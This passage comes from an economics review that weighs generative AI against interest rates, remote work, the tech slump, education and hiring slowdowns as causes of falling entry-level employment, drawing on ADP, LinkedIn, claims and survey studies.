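| Arts and media (includes translators) | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Business and financial (includes most analysts) | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Office and administrative support (includes support agents) | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
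| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Risk was unusually low in all five groups in 2022. Since then it has risen most in computer work. In the groups that include support agents and most analysts, it is still slightly below its pre-pandemic level, so much of the increase looks like a return to normal. The estimated levels are probably too high, because the researchers multiply one week's claimants by four to approximate a month, and many people claim for several weeks in a row. This should have little effect on comparisons over time.

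Because unemployment claims leave out most beginners, Frank and colleagues also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented among people starting work in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI, compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same stage. The shortfall began before ChatGPT's release and barely changed afterwards. These graduates were also under-represented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to exposed work.

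The decline in the ADP data also began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When restaurants and shops closed in 2020, office staff mostly kept their jobs, so young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. By June 2026 the exposed group was about 17 points below its 2018–2019 position on the same measure, so about 13 points of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020 reversed the earlier gain.

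Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a fading boom should have stopped mattering once the two groups were back where they started. This is a good argument that the boom isn't the whole explanation, since something must have kept pushing the exposed group down. But the decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. The 13-point fall took about 29 months and the 17-point fall about 43, which are both roughly 5 points a year.

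The similar speed could be a coincidence, because part of the earlier fall came from restaurants and shops reopening. Even so, these figures alone do not show that November 2022 was a turning point. Whatever replaced the end of the boom as the cause of the decline could have started at any time in 2022 or 2023.

### Higher interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet consider higher interest rates the most plausible cause of the decline, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion, and hiring is one of the easiest costs to delay. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, the steepest increase in four decades.

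Controlling for interest rates barely changes the ADP study's estimate. The study uses other economists' measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. By that measure, AI-exposed jobs are, if anything, less sensitive than average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

However, the measure is based on changes in rates before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that it covers broader groups of occupations than the AI scores do and does not separate young workers from older ones. If it misses the effect of expensive credit on software firms or consultancies, controlling for it would leave the estimate unchanged whether or not interest rates mattered. The near-identical estimates are therefore weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation than they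 appear to be.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* used government records to study the question by industry. Industries with high AI exposure had not been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Tucker estimated that such changes up to 2023 could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline through mid-2025. That would be up to about 3 percentage points of the 12% fall in the most exposed industries. Tucker found no evidence that interest rates could explain how quickly hiring fell in these industries when ChatGPT came out.

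Frank and colleagues reached a different conclusion using data on unemployment claims. Occupations exposed to AI normally have much lower unemployment risk than others, and this advantage shrank as interest rates rose. The period after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large additional effect, but that effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

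The result shows how easily a study can mistake the effect of higher interest rates for the effect of AI, but the reverse mistake is also possible. US rates rose in 2022 and 2023 and were still high as AI spread through offices, so anything else that grew on a similar schedule would fit the same data. Tucker's comparison is more informative because it draws on how industries responded to earlier rate changes.

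Interest rates have since stabilised and then fallen, while the gap in the ADP data has kept widening. Rates are therefore a less likely explanation for the latest declines, although a single lasting cut in recruitment can keep reducing the number of workers in the youngest age group for up to four years.

### The technology slump and a tax change

Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic and then cut back. Adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A US tax change may have made the slump worse. From the 2022 tax year, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid them. A start-up that spent all its income on developers could therefore owe tax without having made a profit.

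Frank and colleagues present the tax change as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so the earlier change is unlikely to explain why the gap was still growing in 2026.

Both causes should mainly have affected software jobs. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations from the ADP sample, the estimated gap for young workers hardly changed, and excluding technology firms shrank it only slightly. Dominski and colleagues found that most of the decline among under-30s in the national household survey came from office and customer-service work, while technical occupations contributed little.

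The technology sector is also too small to account for much of the graduate job market, as it employs about 10% of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute. A technology slump can explain much of what happened to young software developers, but not what happened to support agents at insurers and shops.

### Remote work

Remote work could reduce entry-level hiring by making beginners more expensive to train. Suppose a junior analyst produces work worth $75,000 a year, costs $55,000 and needs a tenth of a senior colleague's time for supervision. If the senior's time is worth $150,000 a year, the firm gains $5,000 a year. If both work from home and supervision takes a fifth of the senior's time, the firm loses $10,000. It might still hire the junior as an investment, but the investment is worth less if people learn more slowly at home.

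Lambert and Schindler model this mechanism formally and cite evidence for both parts of it. In one study, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their work, and that younger engineers benefited most. The same researchers estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the jobs that can be done from home also tend to be the ones most exposed to AI. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Separating the two effects depends on exceptions such as lawyers and therapists, who can do much of their work from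 home but have relatively low AI exposure, and bank tellers and receptionists, who are highly exposed to AI but have to be on site.

Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of remote work and AI on the share of new hires going to juniors, first separately and then together. The table gives the change in that share from the pre-pandemic years to 2023–2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

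| Comparison | Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupational groups within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When the effects of remote work and AI are estimated together, the remote work estimate keeps more than 80% of its size, while the AI estimate shrinks by about 70%. Lambert and Schindler repeated the test with other measures of both exposures, and remote work had the larger estimate in 21 of 24 versions. Britain was a partial exception, because AI exposure also had a significant negative effect in one of its two comparisons of hires.

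They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced their share of junior hires and low-experience adverts by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms that had not advertised such jobs but had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. This is the best evidence that remote work itself had an effect, although firms that chose it may have differed in other ways. They had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI.

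The comparison may favour remote work as the explanation, because the remote-work score comes from arrangements that employers offered in 2021 and 2022, whereas the AI score is a 2023 judgement of what the software could do. When two causes overlap, a statistical model tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this by adding random error to the AI score, and the model rarely misattributed the effect to remote work. But the errors in exposure scores may not be random. Employers may have adopted AI quickly in some highly rated occupations and hardly at all in others, and the simulation does not cover that.

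Lambert and Schindler's result also concerns the junior share of hiring, not the number of juniors hired. If AI led a bank to cut its graduate intake from 40 to 30 and its experienced hires from 80 to 60, the junior share would stay at a third. They say their evidence does not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

### Why two teams disagree about remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to their analysis, and the gap for young workers shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found that, among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young new hires.

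Lambert and Schindler use job adverts and online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, while the ADP study uses records of everyone on the payroll at client firms. Lambert and Schindler identify beginners by a seniority level based on job title and work history, and the ADP study identifies them by age.

If a consultancy hires 20 graduates a year, all aged 23, and renames the job from "junior analyst" to "associate", the seniority data could show it hiring no juniors, while the payroll data would show no change. If a firm instead replaced its 23-year-olds with 35-year-old career changers on the same junior title, the payroll data would show fewer young workers, while the seniority data would show no change. Nobody has shown that either practice is common.

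Dominski and colleagues ran a third test, using a household survey that asks people whether they work from home. When they held constant how much remote work had changed in each occupation, the decline among under-30s was almost the same. When they also held constant how common remote work was to begin with, the estimated decline shrank by up to about half and became less precise.

This suggests that both causes contributed. The ADP study may understate the role of remote work, since the decline measured in the survey shrank more.

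Studies of other outcomes tend to favour remote work as the explanation. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was higher where more jobs could be done remotely. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure. New York Fed economists quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) concluded that remote work had "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' recent difficulties and that AI might matter more in future.

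Remote work and AI may also work together. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic turned junior office work into separate digital tasks, which software can take over. A manager who already sends assignments to a trainee by message can send the same assignments to a chatbot, or to an outsourcing firm abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If so, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may have come through AI.

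### Education

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees cuts the ADP estimate from 17.9 points to 9.1. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the lower estimate is consistent with no gap or with one as large as the original.

Education could be a rival explanation for the decline, or it could be part of how AI causes it, since AI is supposed to replace the textbook knowledge that degrees provide. Suppose AI cuts entry-level hiring by 10% in every occupation that mainly employs graduates and has no effect elsewhere. Controlling for education means comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates. AI would have affected these equally, so its estimated effect would be zero even though it caused every lost job.

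Now suppose that AI has no effect, but students who missed classes in the pandemic leave university less well prepared, so employers cut hiring in the same occupations by 10%. The data would look the same, and an estimate of zero for AI's effect would be correct.

For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education control as a range of roughly 9 to 18 points. That is reasonable, but the lower end could be smaller, because the estimate with the control is 5.9 points among firms present since 2021.

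They also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates, which is more useful for comparing analysts with support agents. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, with little difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. This looks like a general weakness in graduate work, which makes it hard to attribute any decline among junior analysts to AI. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extended to workers aged up to 30. Weak demand for graduates cannot easily explain that pattern, or the losses that Dominski and colleagues found among young people without degrees, so the case for an AI effect is stronger for support agents.

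Frank and colleagues tested more directly whether AI has made what students learn less valuable. They used 3 million course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI can do. Among people who started their first job after ChatGPT's release, those with more of this coursework found work slightly sooner and, in highly exposed occupations, earned slightly more.

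This is some evidence against the idea that AI has made textbook knowledge worthless. But the effects are small, the pay figures are a data company's estimates, and the latest syllabuses date from 2017. Students also choose their courses, so those who took more writing or programming may have been more employable for other reasons. In the same analysis, the extra pay from entering a highly exposed occupation fell by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, as it would if demand for exposed work had fallen.

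### An ordinary hiring slowdown

A general slowdown in hiring affects young people first, even without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes the US job market as "low-hire, low-fire". Firms keep the staff they have, people change jobs less often, and newcomers struggle to find work. The employment rate of young adults has been falling relative to that of mid-career people since April 2023.

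Meng and Chen tested whether the present gap is unusual by looking for similar gaps in earlier downturns. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the government records behind Tucker's study, for the 21 states with data covering all the periods. They compared young workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, made the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44, and subtracted one result from the other, a method economists call a triple difference.

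The table shows the calculation for the latest period, from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. The figures are employment changes in log points, which are close to percentages. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the published figures.

| Age group | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
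| 35–44 | +2.3 | about +7.0 | about −4.7 |
| Young minus older | | | −17.8 |

The same calculation gives −16.8 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and −19.3 for the recession of 2008–2009. Generative AI cannot have caused either gap, so a gap of the present size is not proof that AI is responsible. Meng and Chen did not formally test whether the three gaps are equal, and each has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. The −17.8 measures something different from the nearly identical ADP figure, which compares young workers in different occupations without subtracting the change among older ones.

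In both earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell among older as well as young workers. This time it fell only among the young. The number of older workers rose slightly, though the increase is too small to distinguish from zero, and total employment was growing. In the earlier downturns, firms that did exposed work were shrinking, and beginners were affected most. Now firms seem to be keeping or adding experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

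AI could explain this change, since it is supposed to replace beginners' work and help experienced staff. But if employers were neither hiring nor dismissing people, that would also protect older workers at the expense of newcomers. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as a cause either.

The other checks give mixed results. The recent gap is larger than is typical outside downturns. Another check tested whether AI exposure mattered within each broad sector by shuffling the exposure labels among the sector's industries many times and recalculating the gap. About 12% of the shuffles gave a result as extreme as the real one, which is too many to be confident that the gap follows AI exposure rather than differences between sectors, such as finance and retail.

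The result is even less certain in the household survey because it depends heavily on the method. The gap is −12.7 log points when Meng and Chen add up national employment, but only −2.0, and not statistically significant, when they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. The national total is probably the better guide because survey estimates for small groups are very noisy.

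### Comparing the explanations

The shares that researchers attribute to different causes cannot simply be added up, which would give a total of nearly 140%. The 64% for remote work refers to graduates' unemployment since 2019, the figure of up to 25% for interest rates refers to young workers' employment by industry, and the figure of about half for education refers to employment by occupation at ADP's clients. The causes also overlap, because graduate jobs are often jobs that people can do from home.

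The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well it fits the evidence. AI is included for comparison.

| Explanation | Timing | Age | Occupations | How it fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the pandemic boom | A fall from 2021 or 2022 that stops at the old level | Mostly recent hires | Office and technology work | Explains the early fall, but not the further 17 points |
| Higher interest rates | A fall from 2022 that fades after rates peak | Mostly new entrants | Work that depends on credit | Probably a partial cause; up to a quarter of the relative decline in one study, and weaker for 2025–2026 |
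| Technology slump and tax change | A fall from 2022, easing after the 2025 tax change | All ages, with beginners worst off | Software and related jobs | Explains part of the fall among developers, but little for support agents |
| Remote work | A delayed fall as temporary arrangements became permanent | Beginners, who need supervision | Jobs that people can do from home | Strong in data based on job titles; weaker in payroll data, though it may explain up to half the decline in a national survey |
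| Weaker graduate job market | A fall as students affected by the pandemic graduate | New graduates | Jobs that require a degree | Could explain much of any decline among junior analysts, but not losses among people without degrees |
| Ordinary hiring slowdown | A fall from 2022 that ends when recruitment recovers | Young people first | All, but especially jobs that rely on new graduates | Similar gaps followed the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but older workers in exposed industries lost jobs then too |
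| Generative AI | A gradual fall from 2023 that grows as tools improve | Beginners, with little effect on experienced staff | Jobs in which people hand whole tasks to AI | Fits the age pattern and the link with automation, but cannot explain the weakening before ChatGPT |
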